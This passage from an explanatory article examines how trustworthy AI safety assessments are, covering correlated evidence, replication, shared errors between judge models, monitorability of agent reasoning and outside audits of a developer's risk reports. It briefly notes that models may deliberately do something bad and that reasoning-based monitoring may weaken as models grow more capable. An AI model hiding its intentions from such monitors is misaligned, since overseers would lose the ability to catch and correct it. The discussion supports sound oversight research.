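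A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the odds that the model is safe start out even, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the ten papers are independent, the odds rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If they all depend on one assumption, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds are 2 to 1. The chance that the model is unsafe is then one in three, while a reader who treated the papers as independent would put it at about one in a thousand.

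### Would replication catch it?

Science usually corrects a biased result when somebody repeats the work and gets a different answer. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most fields, but argue that alignment can't depend on such corrections. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Replication can still help, but only if the company waits for it before deciding whether to deploy.

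A replication also has to be independent of the original benchmarks and judge. Anthropic released the code for both studies, so anybody can rerun them. A rerun with the same benchmarks and the same Claude judge would show whether the scores were due to luck, but would repeat any mistake in either. In a better replication, other people would choose new tests for the same failure without seeing which ones the agents had used. A commenter on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a simple version of this for a single project. He let Claude see its scores on one hidden set of images, but told it that the true goal was to do well on another set, whose scores it would never see.

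Using a judge from another developer removes the most direct kind of self-preference, but it may not remove errors that the two models share. Developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour like that of Mythos 5 in models from other companies. Researchers could measure how often two judges miss the same errors by planting 100 errors in a set of papers. If each judge misses 20 and the misses are unrelated, both should miss about four of the same errors. If they miss the same 15, the second judge catches only five of the 20 errors that the first misses.

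Published transcripts let outsiders check how an agent got its result, which a finished paper can't show. They work much like the provenance records that conferences now ask for, but they are useful only if the agent's reasoning reflects what it is doing. For now, it often does. Jordan Taylor of UK AISI, in a personal view, writes that people can usually catch models that deliberately do something bad, for example by reading the models' reasoning. He expects this to get harder as models become more capable and more aware of their situation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

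Outside auditors are useful because they can disagree with the company. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this claim. Outside tests can also support a company's conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes METR's findings as consistent with the company's own assessment of how far the model could automate AI research.

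An audit's value depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and say. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own report, and the company had the right to veto or redact the review. The reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions, and they expect future reviews to have different terms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so by August, according to The Next Web.

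Even preparing to share material with an outsider can expose a mistake. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic noticed the transcripts that its July search had missed. An auditor who read only the company's finished report could not have discovered them, so auditors need access to the underlying records and should choose for themselves which ones to read.
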